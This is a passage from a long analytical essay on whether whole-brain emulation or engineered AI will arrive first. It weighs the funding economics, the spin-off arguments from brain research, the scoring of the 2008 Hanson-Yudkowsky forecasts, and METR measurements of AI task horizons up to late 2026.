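These investors appear only near the end, when an attempt has become cheap, and the post does not explain who pays for the decades of work before that. Hanson was counting on trends funded by other customers. This has worked well for compute, because people bought faster chips for games and later for AI. It has worked fairly well for scanning, where software from AI researchers has cut the cost of tracing neurons. It has worked worst for cell models, because hardly anyone outside neuroscience needs to know how a synapse changes over a week.

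The winner would also earn less than those trillions, which depend on exclusive rights. Hanson expected the closest rival to be no more than about a year behind and thought copycats would probably profit more than the pioneers. He also expected regulators and customers to take months or years to accept the product. Carl Shulman, who argued with him in the comments, thought governments would seize the technology. Shulman added that a chief executive who expected ems to upset the whole economic system would have little reason to release them for money.

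In the same comments, Hanson made clear that his scenario assumed emulation without any other form of machine intelligence. The scenario therefore describes how investors would behave if emulation came first, but gives no reason to think it will.

The economist James Miller replied to Hanson the same day with a scenario in which rich individuals and firms fund the first bot at a large loss, because its creators would be sure of a place in the history books. He imagined a group with $300 million renting computers at off-peak times, which might get it about $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours. If the bot needed ten seconds to do one second of human thinking, the group could show the world about a hundred hours of its thought. Miller expected that people would then foresee cheap bots and that governments would spend trillions to get them.

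At $40,000 an hour, $300 million would now buy 7,500 hours, or about ten months of an em running at human speed. A billionaire could already afford the computing, if the 2026 estimate is right. But Miller's budget covers only hardware, and no one can supply a scanned human brain or the cell models to go with it.

### What a distant trillion is worth today

Investors value future money by asking how much they would have to invest now, at the return they could get elsewhere, to end up with the same amount. If a project has a chance $p$ of winning a prize $W$ after $t$ years, and other investments return $r$ a year, it is worth

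$$V = \frac{pW}{(1+r)^t}$$

A 1 percent chance of a trillion dollars is worth $10 billion if the prize arrives immediately. At a 10 percent discount rate, it is worth about $3.9 billion if the prize arrives in 10 years and about $0.57 billion if it arrives in 30. An investor who pays $1 billion up front, the price at which Hanson expected the rush to start, comes out ahead only if the prize arrives within about 24 years.

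A product that reliably earned $61 million a year for 30 years would also be worth $0.57 billion. Thousands of companies earn more than $61 million a year. The product's owner would find out within a year or two whether customers wanted it, and could then improve it or discontinue it, while the emulation investor might learn nothing about demand until year 30.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to emulation, because nobody has to pay for the whole project at the start. Suppose emulating a fly costs $100 million now and has a 40 percent chance of working. If it works, investors spend $1 billion on a mouse ten years from now, with a 25 percent chance of success. If that works too, they spend $30 billion on a human twenty years from now, with a 10 percent chance. The costs roughly follow Schons, the chances are invented, and the overall chance of success is again 1 percent. Paying for all three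 stages regardless of the results would cost $4.9 billion in today's money. Stopping at the first failure cuts the expected cost to $0.70 billion.

The prize, at $0.57 billion, is still worth slightly less than that. But the bet becomes profitable if the last stage has a 13 percent chance of success instead of 10, and no one today can estimate that chance precisely enough to tell the two apart. Discounting alone therefore does not prove that emulation is a bad investment, but it does show that an investor would need confidence in guesses about the 2040s to think it a good one.

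Engineered AI makes the guess harder, because it may be doing most of the same work by then. If there is an 80 percent chance that it takes the market before the first em is ready, the value of the prize falls from $0.57 billion to $0.11 billion. So every advance in engineered AI weakens the commercial case for emulation, even if it also helps researchers trace neurons.

### The money in 2025 and 2026

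The accounts of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrate how revenue pays for the next step. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing infrastructure. Two quarters later, it earned more than two dollars. In May 2026 it raised another $65 billion, and it has signed contracts for $630 billion worth of computing.

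Whether this business is profitable depends on the measure. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, of which $72.4 billion came from non-cash accounting charges. Excluding those and a few other items, such as pay in shares, the company made an operating profit of $1.62 billion.

The largest technology companies spend far more. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, plan to invest up to $828 billion in data centers, chips and other infrastructure in 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. The first four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that this was 84 percent more than a year earlier and 84 percent of their spending in all of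 2024.

Emulation has far fewer people and far less money. Fewer than 500 people work on it directly, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the total is below 5,000 even when neighboring areas of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of their findings, puts global funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years, or about 1 percent of the annual budget of the US National Institutes of Health. That money is spread across many small academic grants, and most of it goes to research with other aims. One 2026 estimate puts funding for emulation itself in the low tens of millions of dollars a year.

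The five technology companies plan to spend as much every five or six hours as the world spends on basic neuroscience in a year. That comparison exaggerates the gap in research money, since data centers mostly serve customers and not all of the companies' spending is for AI. But even if only a hundredth of their spending went to research, it would be roughly 15 times what the world spends on basic neuroscience.

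The figures also complicate the third premise, because AI investors are not especially cautious either. They are betting heavily on revenue that does not exist yet. Four of the five companies, all except Microsoft, spent more cash in the third quarter than their businesses brought in. At the end of October the companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology shares, lost more than a trillion dollars in market value in one day, partly because of worries about this spending. About 70 percent of Anthropic's computing contracts require it to pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

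Investors will evidently fund a distant goal, but in this case they had already seen earlier versions sell. Anthropic had 950 customers spending more than $100,000 a year in September 2025 and later reported 11,900. An emulation company cannot show investors comparable customer growth.

### What emulation could sell earlier

Proponents can object that the second premise counts only labor. Zanichelli and colleagues list two earlier benefits: a better understanding of how perception, memory and decisions arise, and a way to test treatments for neurological and psychiatric illness faster and more cheaply than in living patients or animals. Schons thinks researchers could run at least some experiments digitally first, which would save money in fields such as mental health.

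Drug testing is the most valuable of these, but it may require more biological detail than an emulation needs to think. A drug acts on particular receptors, and the moderately detailed model that would fit on 20,000 chips does not represent their chemistry. Common antidepressants take weeks to work, partly because they depend on slow changes in the brain that modelers understand least, so a frozen emulation would be useless for testing them. A drug company would also have to trust the model's predictions about compounds unlike any used to check it. The most profitable early product might therefore arrive after the first working em.

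Disease models have a similar problem. Scans of affected brains might reveal the faulty wiring behind an illness without any emulation, and a model of an illness caused by faulty chemistry has to include that chemistry.

Controllers for small robots are a more plausible early product. A single graphics chip can simulate an entire insect nervous system, so a fly emulation would be cheap to run and would not have to compete with human wages. Real flies avoid obstacles and land upside down, and a manufacturer of tiny drones might pay for those abilities. But the emulation would also include behaviors a drone doesn't need, such as seeking out rotting fruit, and the manufacturer would have to build an interface between the fly's brain and a body it did not evolve for. Brunton's digital sphinx suggests that a network trained for that interface might be able to control the drone without the fly's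 brain.

Companies could also sell tools made along the way, such as microscopes, chemical labels and tracing software, but most of the customers are neuroscience laboratories that depend on the same small grants. The revenue would also help mainly with scanning, which money can already speed up, and much less with cell models.

Proponents have not yet worked out how large these markets are. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* lists projects that more funding could pay for, and one of the cheapest, at about $100,000, is a report on "unit economics, potential market sizes". The lack of such a report is only weak evidence that the markets are small, but it makes asking an investor for $100 million harder.

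The most certain early benefit of emulation research is knowledge, which companies find hard to sell. A good model of a fly's memory would be useful to neuroscientists, but most of them would expect to read about it for free.

### Governments and charities

Governments and charities pay for knowledge, and they can wait longer than investors. At a discount rate of 3 percent, closer to what a government might use, the 1 percent chance of a trillion dollars in 30 years is worth $4.1 billion instead of $0.57 billion. A government can also count benefits to imitators and customers, which a private investor has to ignore.

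The usual precedent is the Human Genome Project, in which the United States, several other countries and the British charity Wellcome sequenced most of the human genome between 1990 and 2003 for about $3 billion. Private money arrived late, much as it does in Hanson's scenario. In 1998, eight years after the public project began, the company Celera announced that it would sequence the genome itself for a few hundred million dollars.

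The Human Genome Project is an imperfect precedent, because biologists could already sequence DNA in 1990 and the project mainly had to make the process faster and cheaper. Its public laboratories also released new stretches of sequence within about a day, and other researchers used them to look for disease genes long before the whole genome was ready. Brain scanning is quite similar, and a partial wiring diagram is useful to neuroscientists. But a human emulation would cost about ten times as much as the genome project, or more, and scientists do not yet know how to obtain the cell models it would need.

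Governments do fund the part of emulation research that resembles the genome. Schons describes a US National Institutes of Health program, started in 2023, that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033. The program would produce one input to a mouse emulation and is not designed to go further.

One government effort, the Human Brain Project, did aim to simulate the brain. In early 2013 it announced a billion-euro, ten-year funding package to do so at every scale, according to Scientific American's *Big Neuroscience*. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing its narrow goals and its management, and its leaders shifted it toward shared data and software for researchers. It ended in 2023, after spending about €600 million, without having simulated a whole human brain. The project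 is evidence that governments will fund a distant goal, but that the money may later go to a different one.

Public funders can also lose patience with a correct idea, as in an example Hanson used in 2008 to argue against foom. Douglas Engelbart's team in California, which relied heavily on US government money, demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and linked documents in 1968. Engelbart was right about where computers were going, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.

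Large public funding could still change which technology arrives first. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* suggests that a coalition of governments, charities and industry, on the scale of the Human Genome Project or the particle physics laboratory CERN, could build human emulations for more than $10 billion, but it places this about a decade or more in the future. The claim that engineered AI would arrive first also sets aside special efforts of this kind.

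### Whether the money caused the lead

AI research also went through decades of thin returns. In 1973 a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to cut most of its support for AI. The market for expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists, collapsed in the late 1980s, and many AI companies failed with it. Neural networks were unfashionable for much of the 1990s and 2000s, when a few university groups kept working on them with modest grants.

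It is hard to explain how engineered AI survived this if investors fund only what pays at every step. It survived partly because it had some customers even then. By the late 1990s, banks were using neural networks to read more than a tenth of the checks written in the United States. The field also benefited from chips whose development video game players had paid for. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an important image recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network they had trained on two graphics cards made for video games.

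Their success came before the big money. In March 2013 Google bought the three researchers' new company for a reported $44 million, about two months after the Human Brain Project announced its billion euros. These sums do not measure the total funding of either field, since companies were already spending much more than $44 million on machine learning and the European project paid for much besides simulation. But machine learning soon pulled far ahead without the larger grant.

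Money seems to have followed engineered AI's early results and then widened its lead. Companies spent it on larger training runs and more researchers, and the better systems brought in more customers. The commercial argument explains this growth well, but it is weaker at explaining why neural networks worked so well in 2012 and whole-brain models did not. A better explanation is that researchers could train a network on a million labeled pictures from the internet and check its answers within days, while brain modelers lacked the recordings they needed even for a worm.

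Someone with that much money could now afford emulation's known costs. A scan would cost about $100 billion and laboratory measurements up to $10 billion, together about 13 percent of what the five technology companies plan to spend on infrastructure this year. Ordering the scan before anyone has tried the process on a whole mouse brain would still be foolish, and money would not make neurons in a dish mature faster.

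Serious funding would still bring emulation closer. It could pay for several approaches to each problem at once, and worm models are poor partly because the work has lacked money. But a hundred times the funding would not make progress a hundred times faster, and there is no good estimate of how much faster it would be. So the fifth premise is only partly right, because money greatly widened engineered AI's lead, but engineered AI would probably have been ahead with equal funding too.

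A collapse in AI investment would not do much to close the gap between engineered AI and brain emulation. It would slow engineered AI and leave many unwanted chips for sale at low prices, which would make emulations cheaper to run but do little to improve the cell models.

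## Brain research may yield brain-inspired AI before a full copy

According to the spin-off argument, engineered AI would probably still come first even if a government spent tens of billions of dollars on emulation, and the money might speed its arrival. Copying a person requires a nearly complete brain scan and nearly complete cell models, but an AI developer might need only one idea from that work to build a better learning method and could fill in the rest with ordinary engineering. Researchers learn about brains gradually, so the useful idea would probably turn up long before the copy was complete.

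The commercial argument gives a reason to think emulation will never get that kind of money. The spin-off argument is about what would happen if it did. It therefore applies when someone makes a special effort, a case that the claim about the order of arrival does not cover.

### Technology coupling

Most of the people who developed this argument wanted emulation to arrive first. Salamon reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that, in an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, the vast majority of workshop participants thought emulation would be a safer way to reach human-level AI. This naturally raised the question of whether someone should fund it.

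In the talk based on work with Shulman, Salamon considered which of emulation's inputs money could speed up. Hardware is hard to speed up, but automation can make brain imaging faster. Computational neuroscience, which researchers need to interpret the images, looked like the most likely bottleneck, and more funding could help there.

The three inputs probably do not speed up brain-like AI equally. A faster microscope is of little direct use to an AI developer, but a correct account of how synapses learn might be very useful. So the most sensible way to spend money on emulation may also be the one that helps brain-like AI most. Salamon left open whether emulation or brain-like AI would gain more.

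Bostrom calls this relationship technology coupling. Two technologies are coupled if developing one strongly tends to lead to the other, either as a necessary step on the way or as an obvious use of the same knowledge. His example, according to *Superintelligence 27*, an online guide to that part of his book, is that people who try to build emulations may get brain-inspired AI. Someone who prefers emulation to every kind of AI therefore can't pursue it without also risking brain-inspired AI.

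In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) expected that work on emulation would probably spill over into brain-inspired AI first, then produce a crude emulation with a distorted, roughly human mind, and only later a faithful copy of a person. He pointed out that scientists already knew some of the brain's principles: it is a neural network, it learns through reinforcement, and it processes perceptions in a hierarchy. They might need to discover only a few more before somebody could "clobber together" an AI from them.

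That "perhaps" depends on the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky about insights. If intelligence is mostly good design, a few principles from an unfinished emulation could be enough to build AI. If it is mostly content, as Hanson thought, those principles would be worth much less, because a developer who had them would still lack everything a grown person knows. Hanson's view was therefore also a reply to the spin-off argument, but it stopped working as one once developers could get the content from human writing.

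Participants in a two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit tried to put numbers on these questions. They estimated roughly a 14 percent chance of a good outcome if engineered AI came first, and they thought brain-inspired AI was likely to arrive before emulation. Their collective best guess was still that humanity should not accelerate the technology that emulation needs, mainly because they thought a push would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner, which they considered more dangerous. The organizers conceded many shortcomings in how they had collected the estimates, so the workshop is weak evidence about the order of arrival.

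Brain-inspired AI may also be further off than the workshop assumed. Knowing how a neuron works may leave a developer about as far from building a mind as knowing how a transistor works leaves them from writing a chess program. The usual answer is that the brain gives developers a working example of how to put neurons together, which someone with only loose transistors lacks. But to follow that example closely, a developer would need to know the arrangement in detail, which takes much of the same scanning as emulation. In that case brain-inspired AI would still arrive first, though perhaps not by much.

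### Eth's case for probes

Eth worked out which technologies each route depends on. AI built from scratch needs computing hardware and AI research, brain-inspired AI needs hardware and neuroscience, and emulation needs hardware, neuroscience and, in Eth's view, nanoscale neural probes. These devices would be small enough to record activity inside and between the cells of a living brain, and large numbers of them would work at once.

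Progress on anything that both emulation and brain-inspired AI need will speed up both. Extra hardware helps emulation somewhat more, because a copy uses more of it than a simplified design does. Apart from hardware, someone who wants emulation to arrive first should fund what only emulation needs, which for Eth means the probes.

Eth thought emulation unlikely without them because much of the brain's information processing happens inside cells. Neurons compute in their branches as well as their cell bodies, use around 200 signaling chemicals besides the ten or so common ones, and can affect each other through electric fields without any synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed to scan dead brains and work out the rules from experiments on cells in dishes. Eth doubted this would capture enough detail, partly because living systems can behave quite differently in a dish. Researchers still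 have trouble measuring how a synapse changes, which supports that doubt. A developer of brain-inspired AI can work around such gaps by inventing an algorithm that does the same job another way.

But probes would also teach neuroscientists a lot, and some of that knowledge would reach AI developers. Eth accepted that probes would improve brain-inspired AI's chances of arriving before AI built from scratch, but argued that this matters less than it seems. Emulation and brain-inspired AI have similar requirements, so they should arrive fairly close together, and a small push could change which comes first. AI built from scratch might arrive at a very different time, so the same push is less likely to change whether it comes before or after the other two.

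As an illustration with invented figures, suppose brain-inspired AI and AI built from scratch are equally likely to come first, and the gap between their arrival dates has a standard deviation of 30 years. Emulation arrives three years after brain-inspired AI on average, with a standard deviation of five years. If the two gaps are independent, brain-inspired AI has about a 36 percent chance of arriving before both. Now suppose probes speed up brain-inspired AI by three years relative to AI built from scratch, and speed up emulation by three years relative to brain-inspired AI. The chance that brain-inspired AI comes first falls to 27 percent, as Eth would want.

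The result depends on a close race. If emulation trails by twenty years, with a standard deviation of ten, the same probes raise the chance that brain-inspired AI comes first from 49 to 52 percent. Schons's dates for a human emulation run from the late 2040s to nearly 2100, which makes a gap of decades more plausible than one of three years. The argument for probes is therefore good in principle but probably underestimates how far emulation trails.

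### What an unfinished emulation could do for AI

Some people who would welcome a working emulation oppose research toward it because they think partial emulations are dangerous in themselves, as is any theory that comes out of them. A careful team would emulate a mouse before a human. Another team could then take the emulated cortex (the brain's outer layer, which does much of its learning), make it many times larger, and train it like any other machine-learning system. The second team would care only whether the result was useful, not whether it resembled a mouse or a person.

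This would not need much hardware. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. If the 2026 estimate of 20,000 chips per human emulation is right, and a mouse emulation needs the same computing power per neuron, it would run on fewer than 20 chips. A large AI company could try thousands of variations at once. Keeping the work secret would be difficult, since the project would last decades and employ thousands of people.

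Missing data makes the problem worse, because researchers who can't measure every rule that governs a cell will be tempted to let a learning program find rules that make the whole model perform well. Such rules are much easier to find than the ones a human brain uses, and a model's usefulness is much easier to test than its likeness to a person. With enough parts filled in this way, an emulation becomes a neural network with an unusual layout, and developers could have a capable AI well before they could emulate a person.

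How soon brain research would yield brain-inspired AI depends on which part of the brain is useful to AI developers. A frozen human emulation might converse for a minute, but language models already do that at a tiny fraction of the cost. Developers might want the brain's ability to learn new things from little experience. That ability depends largely on the slow rules of synaptic change, which researchers will probably work out last, so the most valuable spin-off might not come until late in the project. It would still come before a human emulation, because a team that knew the rules would have to test them on a mouse and then scan a human brain, which would cost tens of billions of dollars.

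The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that opponents of brain research should distinguish between kinds of it. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he hopes that researchers will reverse-engineer the cortex later rather than sooner, but supports mapping the brain's wiring. The cortex seems to use a fairly uniform learning method, so scientists can study it in small samples, which thousands of papers already describe. A map of a whole brain would add little to this work because it is a snapshot, which may show what an animal has learned but not how it learned it.

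A map should help more with the parts of the brain behind drives such as hunger and loneliness. These parts consist of perhaps a few thousand small groups of neurons, each doing something different. Laboratories characterize around ten groups a year, and at that rate the rest would take centuries. Byrnes wants to know how these groups work because that knowledge might show how to give an AI decent motives and would do less to make AI more capable.

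This is a good defense of brain mapping but not of emulation. An emulation also needs the cortex's learning rules, which Byrnes hopes nobody will find soon, so funding only the safe part of the research would produce an excellent map but no emulation. Byrnes wrote that researchers trying to build emulations would necessarily learn how brains work along the way, and so considered emulation before human-level AI desirable but unrealistic.

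### About a day for $100 million

Few people have tried to estimate how much emulation research would speed up AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by a period on the order of a day. The estimate is low because neuroscience is expected to contribute little to AI progress, even on generous assumptions, and because emulation projects are only a small part of the relevant neuroscience.

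A rough check gives a similar number. The world has spent about $10 billion on basic neuroscience over the past 20 years. If all of that brought AI forward by three months, then $100 million, a hundredth of the total, would bring it forward by about 22 hours. The three months are a guess. If the true figure were two years, $100 million would bring AI forward by about a week.

The same post partly answers Salamon's question about which technology gains more. It assumes that emulation will arrive after human-level AI, and estimates that if that AI is five years away, $100 million would shorten the gap between the two by about 0.3 months, or nine days. On these figures, emulation gains far more than AI from the same money, but nine days makes little difference when the gap is likely to last a year or more.

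The estimate conflicts less than it may appear to with the views of people who fear partial emulations, because it averages over all the ways the money could be spent, most of which lead nowhere. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a discovery that brings AI forward by three years also averages out at about a day. The opponents are worried about a project that comes close to success, which few $100 million projects would. A program costing tens of billions might, and multiplying the one-day figure by several hundred would not be a sound way to estimate its effect.

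### What AI has taken from brains

Most of the ideas AI has taken from neuroscience are decades old. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described neurons as simple on-off units that could carry out logic. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a machine that learned by adjusting the connections between such units. Around the same time David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges at particular angles, and others that seem to combine those cells' signals. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a computer program in 1980. In the late 1980s Yann LeCun and colleagues trained similar networks to read handwritten digits, and a much larger network of this kind won the image recognition contest in 2012.

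Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, came partly from psychologists' experiments on animals and partly from control engineering. It later also contributed to neuroscience, when researchers in the 1990s noticed that certain monkey neurons that release the chemical dopamine behave much like the error signal in these programs.

More recent AI methods borrow less from brain research. Backpropagation, the method used to work out how to adjust a network's connections, is an application of calculus, and many neuroscientists doubt that brains do anything quite like it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of research on machine translation in 2017. Its main operation is called "attention" but is only loosely related to attention in people.

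This history supports the premise that a partial understanding of brains can be enough to improve AI. Hubel and Wiesel recorded from one cell at a time, without a wiring diagram, and their findings were still useful decades later. But the people who made these discoveries were asking what the brain's parts were for, not trying to copy a brain, and emulation's proponents hoped to avoid that kind of question.

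Brain scanning came too late to contribute much to current AI. When the transformer appeared, the largest complete wiring diagrams covered a few hundred neurons. The map of the adult fly brain came out in 2024, after language models had become a mass product. The leading systems of 2025 and 2026 are mostly descendants of the transformer. Developers train them on text, images and code, then improve them with reinforcement learning. Nothing in their published designs comes from a brain scan. Companies keep many details secret, so they may have used some small idea from scanning, but there is no sign of one.

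The best example of borrowing a brain's wiring diagram for AI is a small network that researchers in Austria and the United States used to steer a car in 2020. They arranged its 19 control neurons in a pattern inspired by the *C. elegans* worm, and the network was unusually easy to inspect. Some of the researchers later founded a company that sells small, efficient AI models, but it does not make the leading ones.

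Most of the help has gone from AI to brain research, as in tracing neurons. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman expect AI to drive much of the further progress in mapping brains.

The spin-off argument explains little of why engineered AI is ahead, because the push for emulation that is supposed to produce the spin-off never happened. The argument is true in a weak sense, since brain research did give AI neural networks long before anyone could copy a brain.

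The Human Brain Project came closest to such a push, and its results partly fit Bostrom's expectation. It missed its original goal but helped fund two brain-inspired computers, SpiNNaker in Manchester and BrainScaleS in Heidelberg. Leading AI developers kept using graphics chips, so a spin-off may be easier to get than a copy and still make no difference to the race. A larger push might have produced a more important spin-off, but that remains untested because engineered AI pulled ahead without one.

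### Who would pay for part of a brain

The spin-off argument is in tension with the commercial one. If partial knowledge of the brain is enough to improve AI, emulation research should be able to earn money long before anyone can copy a human brain.

At least one group of investors seems to agree. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a company that wants to build AI models inspired by the human brain. The investors valued it at $2.5 billion, and Bezos supplied about a fifth of the money. Flourish hopes its models will need much less power than today's language models. It estimates that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain to process information. The reported $500 million is about what the world spends on basic neuroscience in a year.

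Hanson's account of how emulation would get its funding has a gap, because cell modeling lacked customers. AI developers could become those customers, since a company that wants to know how the cortex learns has a commercial reason to study how synapses change.

But this money would probably not fund the research through to an emulation. Flourish's investors are buying a share in an AI company. If its scientists find a better learning method, the company can put it in a product at once and will have no commercial reason to go on to scan a person. If they find nothing, the investors will probably stop paying. The commercial argument is therefore only partly right. Unfinished brain research can attract private money, but mostly from people who want to use it for AI.

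## The forecasts against the record of engineered AI

Companies that look to the brain for a better learning method have to compete with language models. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky expected such models in 2008. Hanson pictured engineered AI as hand-coded software that would slowly accumulate content, as Cyc did. Yudkowsky pictured a compact design, built on a few deep insights, that would learn most of the rest by itself.

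The engineered AI that arrived was a large neural network trained on much of what people have written. Its methods were mostly old. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong post from when GPT-4 was the leading model, points out that the network that won the 2012 image recognition contest combined techniques other people had invented. The important change was that its makers wrote it to run on graphics chips, so it could be far bigger and still train within a week. By 2020, according to a commenter on the post, the computation in a large training run had grown more than 10,000-fold.

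The people who build these networks understand only part of what goes on inside them. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that they understand less than 0.01 percent of what happens in the best models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, is more hopeful. He found that a neuron in an early image network, which seemed to respond to both cars and cats for no good reason, was responding to a V shape that both contain. He suspects that much of what looks disordered in these networks has a similar explanation. Chris Potts of Stanford calls that little more than a hunch. Even if Cammarata is right, he explained the neuron years after the network worked.

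This weakened the case for emulation. Training a network also avoids most of the design problem that led Hanson to recommend copying brains, and it doesn't require a brain scan.

### Scoring the 2008 forecasts

The LessWrong post goes through the debate prediction by prediction and assesses whose readers would have been more surprised by the next fifteen years. It concludes that Hanson did a little better overall, mostly on questions about foom, such as whether improvements in one AI project would spread to others. It finds Yudkowsky more accurate on whether AI or emulation would come first.

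The post counts this as only a small point in his favor, because both men had said their dates were very uncertain. Suppose, using invented figures, that Hanson gave engineered AI a 40 percent chance of coming first and Yudkowsky gave it 70 percent. If engineered AI comes first, the result favors Yudkowsky by a factor of 1.75, which is weak evidence about whose judgment was better, and the reasons each man gave are more informative.

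Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc. Today's leading systems don't need its knowledge, and by 2011 Hanson had conceded that it might contain too little information or store it in the wrong form. One commenter thinks the post was too easy on Hanson, arguing that if he admired a project that entered knowledge by hand, he would not have expected a simple network with a lot of hardware to work at all.

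Hanson's forecasts about hardware were better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that a mind about as smart as a person could run on a desktop computer of that year, and perhaps on one from 1996. He expected better algorithms to matter far more than bigger machines. The post calls this one of his worst predictions, since nearly every advance after 2012 used much more computation than the one before.

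Several commenters objected that algorithms mattered more than the post allowed. One argued that sending the 2017 paper on transformers back to 2008 would have helped researchers more than sending them modern chips. There are some numbers to set against this. By one measure, algorithms became 44 times more efficient between 2012 and 2020, while computation per training run grew 10,000-fold. If the two gains multiply, algorithms supplied

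$$\frac{\log 44}{\log(44 \times 10{,}000)} \approx 0.29$$

or a bit under a third of the progress, counted in factors of ten. Another commenter doubted that the figure of 44 measured general progress in algorithms. A third cited estimates that computation was growing about fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the amount needed by anywhere from 1.3-fold to tenfold. On those figures algorithms could by then have been a minor contributor or the main one.

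Yudkowsky was right that an engineered mind would need less hardware than a copied brain, a narrower claim that matters more for which would arrive first. A trained language model runs on a small fraction of the 10,000 to 40,000 chips that an emulation might need.

The evidence on how much AI needs accumulated human knowledge is mixed. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person without studying a single human game. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that such knowledge was worth little, and Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without it. DeepMind's later program for the video game *StarCraft II* needed human games to get started. Language models need enormous amounts of human writing, which favors Hanson. More recently, developers have improved them at coding and mathematics by reinforcement learning, which works well where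 a computer can check the answer. That is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind, but it starts from a model already trained on human writing.

Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement over insights is the hardest to score. The post sides with Hanson, arguing that GPT-4 improved on its predecessor through many small changes. A critic replied that the transformer was a simple idea and that the main difference between the two models was more computation. If so, there were few insights, as Yudkowsky thought, but they were not especially deep.

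Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky expected much of neural networks. In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that deep learning had scaled and generalized much sooner and faster than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. He has also said that he argued for something like this in the debate, and that events went further in his direction than he had argued. The post's author searched the debate for such a prediction and found no clear one.

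Yudkowsky was right that engineered AI would come before brain emulation, but his main reason, that understanding would come before successful imitation, mostly proved wrong. Hanson was right that a capable mind needs a great deal of content and hardware, but he wrongly treated slow progress as inherent in the problem. His 2016 estimate of two to four centuries implies that AI researchers should have covered only 2.5 to 5 percent of the distance to human-level ability between 2016 and 2026.

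### What AI could do by late 2026

The most widely quoted measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the longest time horizon of any model was about an hour.

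Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that publicly available models had reached as much as 27 hours by November 2026, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure comes from a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

Even people who track these measurements professionally have found them hard to predict. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model scored about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. The margin of error on that score ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had too few long tasks.

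The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress, which hardly matters to whether engineered AI or emulation arrives first.

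More seriously, the tests may not resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, using a threshold of 80 percent success instead of 50. For the same models, the forecasts give horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. By his numbers, agents reliably handle tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also considers the objections that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible for anyone, and that Anthropic, which publishes less, may be far ahead.

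The gap is smaller at 50 percent success. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. So their horizon on the company's own work is roughly three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours, but the share of these tasks they complete doubled in seven months.

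Work that requires judgment lags further behind. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

### Whether AI is already transformative

By Karnofsky's definition, AI is not yet transformative. It cannot do everything that human scientists do in developing a major technology, as the test-design results show. It cannot do most of the tasks people were paid to do in 2016, since many are physical and others need more reliability than an 80 percent success rate on 12-minute tasks. It has not driven a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, though it has attracted investment on a similar scale.

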